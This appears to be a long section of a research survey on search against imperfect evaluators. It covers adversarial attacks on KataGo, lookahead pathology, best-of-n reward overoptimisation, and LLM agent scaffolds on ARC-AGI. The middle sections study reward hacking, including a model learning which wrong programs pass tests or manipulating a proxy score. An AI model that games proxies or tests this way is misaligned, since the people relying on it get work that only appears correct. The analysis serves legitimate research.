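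Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games against the 2022 adversary, played from 24 openings that already contained a ring, their mixed network lost 23.9% and a purely convolutional one lost 70.4%. This is a large improvement against an old attack, but Tseng and colleagues' defences also stopped old attacks and then failed against new ones. Both of Ju and colleagues' networks had learned from human games, so self-play can't be the whole explanation either.

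The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to today's versions. Tseng and colleagues attacked three defences with new adversaries, and all three failed. Ju and colleagues did not test theirs against new adversaries.

### Worse moves from a perfect evaluator

KataGo's extra search did not make its play worse, but in some games a longer search chooses worse moves. Researchers call this look-ahead pathology, and they first found it in the 1980s in minimax search, which assumes best play by both sides. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) showed that it can also occur in MCTS, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes.

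They invented a family of games in which every position is a win for one of the two players. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. A player in a losing position has only losing moves. At γ = 0 every move from a winning position keeps the win, and at γ = 1 only one does.

Take γ = 1 with two moves in every position, and suppose the first player is winning and about to move. One move is right and the other is wrong. This table counts the positions after each that are wins for the first player:

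| Moves played | After the right move | After the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 4 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| 5 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

After one move, a perfect evaluator separates the two branches completely. Deeper in the tree, each branch includes more and more positions that arise only after a blunder. The branch that follows the right move always has exactly one more winning position than the other, but the number of positions in each branch doubles with each move. The difference between their shares of winning positions therefore shrinks from 1 to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16.

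A search that visited all these positions equally often would give the two moves almost the same average. If it stopped partway through a level, the particular positions it had visited could affect the averages more than a lead of one. Minimax search with a perfect evaluator would still choose correctly, because it passes the result of best play up the tree instead of an average.

The selection rule in MCTS normally prevents this by visiting strong replies more often, so that the average approaches the result of best play. Nguyen and Ramanujan studied a common version called UCT, whose exploration bonus is c√(log N / n), where N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of visits to the move. They proved that with γ = 1, a search of N positions shows the pathology if c is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)). For 1,000 positions, that is about 8,500, which is very high when the values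 being compared differ by at most 2.

In their experiments, the pathology appeared at much lower settings. They gave UCT an imperfect evaluator modelled on Stockfish's scores and compared searches of 10 to 100,000 positions. With γ = 1, more search led to worse choices at every setting they tried. With γ = 0.9, this happened mainly when each position had many moves and the search explored widely. With γ = 0.5, the pathology almost disappeared.

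Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9, but they did not show that MCTS plays real chess worse with more search. Unlike UCT, AlphaZero's rule also uses the policy's probabilities to concentrate visits on a few moves. In the chess and Hex experiments described earlier, programs that used a network this way generally became stronger with more search.

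### Policy and value in disagreement

AlphaZero can also play perfectly with search while its network contains serious errors. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four. The correct result of any position in these games can be computed, so they could check the network's values directly.

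In noughts and crosses, the program soon learned to play optimally, but its value output was confidently wrong in about 4% of all legal positions, for example predicting a loss in a won position. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. In some, the policy chose the winning move even though the value output predicted a loss. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the policy was wrong instead, and tree search can hide either kind of error.

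Grupen and colleagues trace the disagreement between the policy and the value to AlphaZero's training loss, which has no term for agreement between them. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) adds that search makes it practical to explore a large game but keeps the policy network from learning a general rule for choosing moves.

To measure disagreement, Grupen and colleagues built a second set of move probabilities from the value output. Each legal move a receives a probability proportional to e^v(a), where v(a) is the predicted value of the position after it. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the program's usual move probabilities π and the new ones q:

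D = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / q(a))

The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as they differ. For the larger games, the researchers looked for weak spots by forcing the program to play its least favoured move, which leads to positions that were probably rare in training. They kept the endgame positions with large value errors. In Connect Four, there were over 50,000 of these, with an average divergence of 0.975.

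That number exaggerates the conflict, because even a perfect value output can't bring D to zero. If one of seven moves in Connect Four wins and the other six lose, the correct values of +1 and −1 give the winning move a probability of only 0.55. A policy that is certain of that move would have a divergence of 0.59. Grupen and colleagues still reduced the average divergence to 0.425 by changing the training. They sometimes chose moves by the value output alone, and they added rotated or mirrored positions on which its predictions were inconsistent. The average squared value error, which can be at most about 4, fell from 2.36 to 1.29.

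They suggest that faults like these may contribute to KataGo's losses. This is still a guess, because they used small networks and simple games. But KataGo's errors also occur in positions that ordinary self-play rarely produces.

### The empty translation

In machine translation, a better search can make the output much worse. The translation networks of the late 2010s gave every possible next token a probability at each step. The probability of a whole translation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the program was supposed to find the most probable translation. It couldn't check them all, so it used beam search, which extends several partial translations and keeps only the most probable few, often ten, after each step.

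Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search exactly. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability. Their program could therefore abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100:

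| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token each time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, ten candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the network's most probable translation was empty. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens and the network gives each a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of about 0.0008, so the empty translation is more probable if the network gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately. Beam search avoids this because at least ten first words are usually more probable than stopping, so it discards the empty translation at the first step.

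Beam search had therefore been hiding a flaw in the network's scores, and a wider beam exposes more of it. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, reports that BLEU peaked at a beam size of ten and then fell as the translations became too short. Stahlberg and Byrne found that other kinds of network also gave empty translations the highest score, though a larger transformer did so for only 25.8% of sentences.

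Forbidding very short translations didn't solve the problem, because exact search then tended to choose translations only slightly longer than the minimum. Dividing each score by the translation's length worked better. On the sentences where this could be tested, exact search reached 36.4 BLEU, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. These figures come from dedicated translation networks from 2018 and 2019, not the general language models that people now use for translation.

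### Telling a bad score from a bad search

*Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) argues that researchers need to separate a translation model from its search algorithm before they can evaluate the model. Exact search does this because it always returns the translation the model scores highest, so any bad translation must be due to the model. Nguyen and Ramanujan isolated the search instead, by proving that it could fail even with a perfect evaluator. Neither method is available for KataGo, because nobody can search Go exactly or build a perfect evaluator for it. The evidence for KataGo is less direct, but it suggests an error in its value estimates that a practical search often can't look far enough ahead to correct.

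Finding a fault in the evaluator doesn't show how the evaluator works. KataGo's network might evaluate ring-shaped groups by their appearance, or it might compare a few continuations within its layers and use a faulty test for whether a group is safe. KataGo would lose the same games in either case, and more external search would help equally.

Ju and colleagues' work on ladders comes closer to this question. A ladder is a long zigzag chase across the Go board, and people usually work through it move by move to see whether the fleeing stones escape. Ju and colleagues trained a probe on each of their networks to predict the outcome. The probes were right for 80% of ladders with the mixed network and 59% with the convolutional one, so the mixed network's activations contain a good deal of information about how a long sequence will end. But the outcome depends largely on whether a friendly stone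 lies in the ladder's path, and a network that can relate distant points could check for one without following the chase.

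## Best-of-n sampling against an imperfect score

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers independently and keeps the one with the highest score, so anyone who knows n can calculate how strongly it selects for high scores. The pressure that KataGo's search puts on its value network is hard to calculate, because each visit depends on the results of earlier ones.

### How far selection moves the output

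The usual measure is the KL divergence, which Grupen and colleagues used to compare AlphaZero's policy with its value output. Here it compares the answers a model writes when asked once with the answers the program returns after selection. It is the average, over the returned answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each one, and its unit is the nat.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, simplify the calculation by replacing each score with its percentile, u, which runs from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in this range. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density at u is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, and this is also the factor by which selection changes an answer's probability. The average of ln u over the selected answers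 is −1/n, so the average logarithm of the factor is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 4.55 for n = 256. Once n is large, doubling it adds about 0.69 nats.

The formula is exact if no two answers ever tie. A real model sometimes writes the same answer twice, which leaves the program less to choose from, so in general the formula is an upper bound:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

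If a model always writes the same answer, the KL divergence is zero for every n. The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as before.

### A score that is half error

The KL divergence measures how far selection moves the output, but not whether the output improves. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, where the two are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so the highest score among 16 answers averages 1.77 × √2, or about 2.50.

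Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The selected answer's quality is therefore about 1.25, half of what someone who trusted the score would expect. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normally distributed errors. Quality's share of the selected score is the variance of quality divided by the total variance of quality and error. This share doesn't change as n increases, so true quality keeps rising, though more slowly than the score. Normally distributed error therefore makes best-of-n less effective, but it can't explain why a larger n would make the answers worse.

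### Errors with heavy tails

The result changes if very large errors are more common. Suppose instead that every error is at least 1, and that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x². Half of the errors are then below 1.42, but one in 100 is above 10 and one in 10,000 is above 100. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

The largest of n errors is typically around √n or a little more, while the highest quality among n answers grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n). Among 10,000 answers, the largest error is likely to be over 100 and the highest quality about 3.9. The program almost always returns the answer with the largest error, and because error and quality are independent, that answer is on average no better than one picked at random.

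This table gives the average quality of the selected answer in each case:

| n | KL (nats) | No error | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.7 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 0.17 |

With 10,000 answers and heavy-tailed error, the average quality is about 0.03. Beyond a few hundred answers, the gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

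Independent errors in the score can cancel the benefit of selection but can't make the result worse than a single random answer. That happens only if the highest-scoring answers are worse than average. Suppose that answers between the 50th and 95th percentiles of the score are right and all others are wrong. Best-of-n then succeeds with probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ, which is 45% for one answer, 75% for four, 44% for 16 and 4% for 64. The score is a good guide except in the top 5%, but when n is large, the selected answer nearly always comes from that range.

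### The same pressure outside and inside the weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as imperfect proxies that predicted which of two answers the gold model preferred.

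They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the proxy selected among answers from a fixed language model. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores changed the language model's weights. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between methods and proxies. With both methods, the gold reward rises and then falls, a pattern called overoptimisation. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

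Larger proxies had smaller β, so quality declined more slowly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length when it no longer improves the answer.

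Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. This doesn't mean reinforcement learning is safer, because some of that divergence can come from changes that don't affect the score. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves were much more alike, although reinforcement learning gained less gold reward at first and reached a slightly higher peak. In these experiments, training the weights instead of selecting among samples did not prevent overoptimisation.

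Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preference data. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. A quadratic curve in d, which Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the data don't show which formula is right.

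Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer and larger models and studied how much the proxy's training data matters. In their theoretical model, where quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a proxy trained on M comparisons can't raise average quality by more than roughly

σ√(2 · min(K, ln M))

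where K is the KL divergence. If the proxy were perfect, only K would matter. For best-of-16 the limit would be 1.92 standard deviations, and the actual gain in the table above is 1.77, so best-of-n comes close to the maximum. With limited data, pushing K much beyond ln M brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and drew 8,192 answers for each of 128 test prompts. The highest gold reward that best-of-n reached rose approximately with √(ln M), so going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the theoretical limit by only about 40%. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln M fitted almost as well, and both fitted far better than curves based on M or √M.

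Aouad and colleagues approximated the ideal result of reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring answers among the 8,192. They did not train any language model by reinforcement learning, so its direct comparison with best-of-n still depends on Gao and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3 models. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a proxy, which they thought their own models could not do.

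### When best-of-n is close to optimal

Some of this loss is unavoidable with an imperfect score, and some comes from always taking the top-scoring answer. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. It uses ε for the reward model's typical error on answers the language model ordinarily writes, and a coverage coefficient, C, for how rare good answers are. If the model gets a problem right 5% of the time, C is 20.

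If quality runs from 0 to 1, then leaving out constants and logarithms, the average quality that best-of-n loses compared with always giving a good answer is at most

C/n + ε√n

The first term reflects the risk of drawing no good answer, and it falls as n grows. The second term reflects errors in the score. Best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely, so the average squared error can be up to n times as large among selected answers as among ordinary ones, and the typical error up to √n times as large.

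With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the bound reaches its minimum of 0.24 at about 250 answers. At 10,000 answers it is about 1, which guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss much smaller than ε√C, which is about 0.045 here. So in general, best-of-n can fall well short of the best guarantee even with the best choice of n.

Best-of-n sampling does much better when no good answer is especially rare compared with the others. This is true of problems whose answers are simply right or wrong, and the first term of the bound then becomes e^(−n/C). In the same example, 90 answers reduce the bound to about 0.11. Apart from a logarithmic factor, this is as good as any method can guarantee, but the second term still grows if n is too high.

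Huang and colleagues propose a method called inference-time pessimism that avoids this growth. The program draws many answers and uses their scores to set a threshold. It then accepts an answer at random, with a probability proportional to how far its score is above the threshold. A parameter, β, controls how cautious the choice is, so n can grow without making the selection stricter. The method's guarantee matches the lower limit up to a constant factor.

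They compared it with best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 answers per problem. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer:

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 |

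With the weakest reward model, OASST, best-of-n was worse than no selection. With the two strongest, it was about as good as the pessimistic method. The comparison favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues chose its best β but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They suspect the differences were small because these problems are marked right or wrong, and they expect a larger benefit when graders also check the reasoning.

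### Finding the peak

Khalaf and colleagues keep best-of-n but try to stop increasing n before true quality declines. They call the point where true quality peaks the hacking threshold. They prove that if each percentile of the score has a fixed average true quality, then true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. A program that has found a peak therefore doesn't need to check larger n for a higher one.

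The HedgeTune algorithm needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true scores. It estimates the average true score at each percentile of the proxy score, then calculates which n gives the highest average true score overall. In the example where only answers from the 50th to 95th percentiles are right, it would choose n = 4. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). Raising λ favours high-scoring answers more strongly, and setting it to zero makes all n answers equally likely to be picked.

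In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues changed the scores of 60,000 answers to a single prompt so that the proxy and true quality disagreed only in the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, tuning λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also tested proxies trained on up to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning found the peak when quality rose and then fell, and the best setting was no selection when the proxy always disagreed with the gold reward.

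The main limitation is that the method needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger reward model or a language model judge in a one-time calibration. Either one makes errors of its own, and if it shares the proxy's weaknesses, the calculated threshold will be too high. The threshold may also be wrong for prompts unlike those in the calibration sample.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

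Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of answers that the reward model is likely to misjudge. Their method, called caution, trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. Its prediction error is small on familiar answers and large on unusual ones. For each new answer, the program subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score, then picks the answer with the highest adjusted score as usual.

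Yu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OASST, the reward model that had failed in Huang and colleagues' experiment. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K training problems and raised n from 1 to 512. Each cell gives the peak accuracy followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
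| Reward model with caution | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone rises and then drops by nearly eight points. With caution, it peaks higher and loses only 1.5 points by 512 answers, so Yu and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe this curve as steadily improving. They also report a 15.5% improvement over the reward model alone, but that compares caution's peak with the reward model's accuracy at 512 answers. When both use 512 answers, the difference is 9.6 percentage points.

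In the last row, choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model's score was nearly as good as the combination on GSM8K and better on the two harder sets. The score therefore contributed little or did harm on these tasks, which may explain part of the gain. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format, so some of the improvement may come from choosing answers that follow the format.

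A penalty on unfamiliar answers also lowers the scores of correct solutions that use an unusual method. Yu and colleagues found that the weight of the penalty did not need precise tuning on GSM8K, but the best weight depends on how reliable the reward model is. The predictors that reproduced the activations most closely were worse at detecting unusual answers, because they reproduced the activations for those answers too.

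### Tests, proof checkers and imperfect verifiers

The errors in these experiments come from learned evaluators. Unit tests and proof checkers don't use learned scores, and Huang and colleagues give both as examples of what the true reward might be. If passing the check is all that matters, ε is zero and the term ε√n disappears, so drawing more answers can only help.

People usually want a correct program, however, and a wrong program can pass a limited set of tests. Huang and colleagues cite work by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) on the limits of resampling with imperfect verifiers as part of the evidence for overoptimisation. A short calculation gives one such limit. Suppose that a model writes a correct program with probability p, that correct programs always pass, and that wrong ones pass with probability f. The share of passing programs that are correct is

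p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 5% and f = 2%, a program that keeps drawing until a sample passes will be right at most 72% of the time, however many attempts it makes. With the perfect checker in the earlier example, 64 attempts were enough to reach 96%.

The same tests are much less reliable on harder problems. If p is 0.1% and f is still 2%, fewer than 5% of the programs that pass are correct. After 100 attempts, the system will have accepted a correct program about 4% of the time and a wrong one about 84% of the time, compared with 2% for a wrong one after a single attempt. If a wrong program does more harm than no program, extra attempts make the system worse, even though its success rate goes up.

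This failure differs from overoptimisation against a reward model because a pass-or-fail test can't score a wrong program above a correct one. If attempts are independent, the share of correct programs among those that pass therefore stays the same as attempts increase. A model that learned which mistakes the tests miss could raise f, much as the adversary trained against KataGo found positions that KataGo's value network misjudged. Getting an invalid proof past a proof checker is much harder, though the checker verifies only the theorem it is given.

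### Turning the selection down

In best-of-n sampling, the strength of selection is set by n, a number in the program that an operator can read, lower for a particular task, or set to 1 to get the original model back. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so developers need a saved copy from before training to undo it. To get a weaker version, they generally need another saved copy or a new training run. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising KL divergence during training had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, although they thought this might depend on their training settings.

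Khalaf and colleagues offer a partial substitute for retraining. They draw the number of answers from a Poisson distribution and add one, which closely matches the results of an ideal model trained to maximise the proxy score with a KL penalty. In their calculations, the difference in KL divergence was at most 0.007 nats. An operator could therefore try several strengths of optimisation by changing the mean of the Poisson distribution.

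Best-of-n also can't make any answer more than n times as likely. Suppose a model writes a certain harmful answer once in a million attempts. Best-of-16 can return it at most 16 times in a million, even if the evaluator gives it the highest possible score. Training that moved the model by the same KL divergence, 1.84 nats, could make it give that answer about one time in six, so two methods with equal KL divergence can carry very different risks.

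Adjusting n gives developers only limited control. They can't tell from n alone where quality starts to fall, and Huang and colleagues note that this point can differ from prompt to prompt. Setting n to 1 also doesn't undo what the model learned from earlier training on a reward model. And if developers distil the selected answers into the model, as described earlier, lowering n afterwards won't remove the effects of that selection.

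## Deployed language-model agents and their scaffolds

Best-of-n sampling chooses once, after the model has written all its answers. A language-model agent works in steps and sees the result of each before taking the next, so a run may involve thousands of choices. The model makes some of them and the scaffold's code makes others.

### Who decides what in one run

Suppose an agent has to repair a faulty program. The scaffold sends the model the task, a list of tools and any notes from earlier. The model asks to read a file, the scaffold fetches it and adds the contents to the next prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model says it has finished or the budget runs out. The choices usually divide like this:

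| Step | The model chooses | The code chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The next action or draft | What the prompt contains |
| Call tools | Which tool to use, and with what input | Which tools exist and which commands to refuse |
| Store notes | What to write down | How much of the history to keep |
| Test | When to try out a draft | Which tests count |
| Retry | Whether to repair a draft or start again | How many attempts to allow |
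| Select | The winner, if a model acts as judge | The winner, if a score or a vote decides |

Even when the code makes no selection among attempts, the model may search a great deal in the text it writes.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

Developers rarely test the same model with two scaffolds under similar conditions. The clearest recent comparison uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

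In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for the model with two harnesses, on games that the public can't see:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost in $1,000s, Standard | Cost in $1,000s, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
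| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long.

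OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

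The likeliest explanation for Astra's 37-point gap between the two harnesses is that Astra was already exploring and planning in its own text, and the Standard harness kept making it start again. When Taufeeque and colleagues similarly disrupted their Sokoban agent by repeatedly erasing its stored routes, its solve rate collapsed. The gap isn't a gain from external search, because neither harness, as described, drafts several moves and picks the best. It didn't come from extra computation either, since Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter across the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that it solved with both harnesses.

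The bottom row of the table complicates this explanation. If setting effort to "none" really switches off private reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve and must have helped in some other way, perhaps by keeping a better record of the game. The published scores give only the combined effect of retained reasoning and compaction.

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize defines an AGI as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games through the Standard harness. It will publish both scores from now on, and it does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

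OpenAI concludes that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation, and recommends testing with the settings its own products use. OpenAI's launch post quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. His claim is based on the adapter runs, in which Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

Both positions are reasonable, but many reports compared scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, so replacing the model added about 55 points, and replacing the harness around Astra added another 37. Dividing the whole gain fairly between model and harness would also require Sol's score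 with the adapter on the same games. OpenAI's 38.3% can't be used for this because it comes from the public games.

The Next Web also reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A model's low score with a minimal harness is evidently a poor guide to what it can do with a better one.

### Search programs that the model writes

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. For each game, Astra built a set of tools that included search algorithms and planners. In a maze-like game with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added others for combat and moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

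This is external search, but nobody at OpenAI or ARC Prize wrote its code. People wrote AlphaZero's search and training produced its evaluator, whereas in PRO-LONG the network also wrote the search, for one game, while playing it. An auditor who read only the harness before the run would have found a way to execute code but no planner.

### Land's search program for ARC-AGI-2

Other scaffolds do contain a search that a person designed. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in the same series, shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks the solver to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a system that one independent researcher built around three companies' models:

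1. The code asks GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 for up to 29 answers. Eight come from text prompts, ten from pictures of the grids, and eleven from programs that the models write.
2. If the early answers agree strongly, the code skips the remaining, more expensive requests.
3. Three copies of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads all the answers together with their reasoning, and names a first and a second choice.
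4. The code gives two points to each first choice and one to each second choice, then submits the two grids with the most points.

Language models generate and evaluate the candidates, while the code sets the breadth of the search and adds up the points. The evaluator compares all the candidates side by side, whereas a reward model scores each one separately.

The system scored 72.9% on tasks that ARC Prize keeps private, the highest score on the leaderboard in February 2026. Land describes the next two entries, GPT-5.2 Pro with 54.2% and Gemini 3 Pro with 54.0%, as standalone models. However, the Gemini entry is listed on the leaderboard under the company Poetiq and labelled "Refine.", so it was probably another scaffold.

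Land's analysis of the public tasks covers 167 test grids. At least one candidate was right for 144 of them, and the system got 128 right. The judges passed over a correct candidate 17 times, and once they combined parts of several wrong answers into a right one.

Choosing the two most common answers without judges would have solved 120 grids. Most of the system's strength therefore came from collecting many varied answers, and the judges raised the total by eight. They were most useful when the majority was wrong. On one task, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another, and the judges picked the only correct candidate.

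Early stopping worked well for easy tasks. The code stopped after eight candidates on 37 grids, and 36 of those answers were right. On the other grid, every model made the same simplifying assumption about a legend that matched symbols to colours. Land thinks more candidates would not have helped, for the same reason that a longer search didn't correct an error that KataGo's value network repeated throughout a branch.

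### Do the gains move into the model?

Land submitted the system on 15 December 2025, and ARC Prize announced the result on 3 February 2026. Land notes that models released between those dates had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost, and expects this to continue. On 27 February, Imbue (2026) reported 95% with Gemini 3.1 Pro in an evolutionary scaffold, and called this comparable to the best results for closed models. Land's score was therefore out of date within a month of its announcement, though Imbue's result also depended on a scaffold.

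In an earlier and clearer case, a model overtook a scaffold. Berman recalls in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* taking first place on the original ARC-AGI in December 2024 with 53.6%. Two weeks later, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, easily beat that score.

Training can move search from the scaffold into the weights, since reinforcement learning captures part of the benefit of repeated sampling. But a better model has not necessarily changed in this way. A reasoning model may instead search in its generated text, which is separate from both the scaffold and the weights. A newer model may just be better at grid puzzles, without any search replacing the scaffold's. A company may also run several attempts behind a service it sells as a single model, and a customer could not tell this from the score.

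The gap between a model's scores with and without a scaffold also shrinks partly because scores cannot exceed 100%. Imbue's scaffold multiplied the score of Kimi K2.5, an open model, by 2.8, which no scaffold could do for a model that already scores above 36%. The absolute gain must also shrink as the model's score without the scaffold approaches 100%, whether or not the model has learned anything like the scaffold's search.

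Differences in budget also make the comparison harder. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, while Land's system cost $38.99 per task, about 20 times as much. Some of that money was probably wasted. In the public run, only 2,216 of 14,106 requests to GPT-5.2 succeeded, and Land thinks that failures and retries inflated the cost of the official run as well. The official run also lacked GPT-5.2's tools, because the privacy settings disabled them, so the public and official scores come from rather different versions of the system.

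Finding out which parts of a scaffold matter requires removing them one at a time. Land didn't do this because each full run cost about $2,400. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) examines this question for an ARC-AGI-3 agent that had combined three ideas: writing a runnable model of the game, simplifying it on a schedule, and checking it by exact replay. To compare them, Rodionov built four versions of the agent, starting with one that used only text.

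Sometimes the extra parts contribute nothing. ARC Prize reports that one winning entry in the first milestone prizes of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition achieved its best score with all of them turned off.

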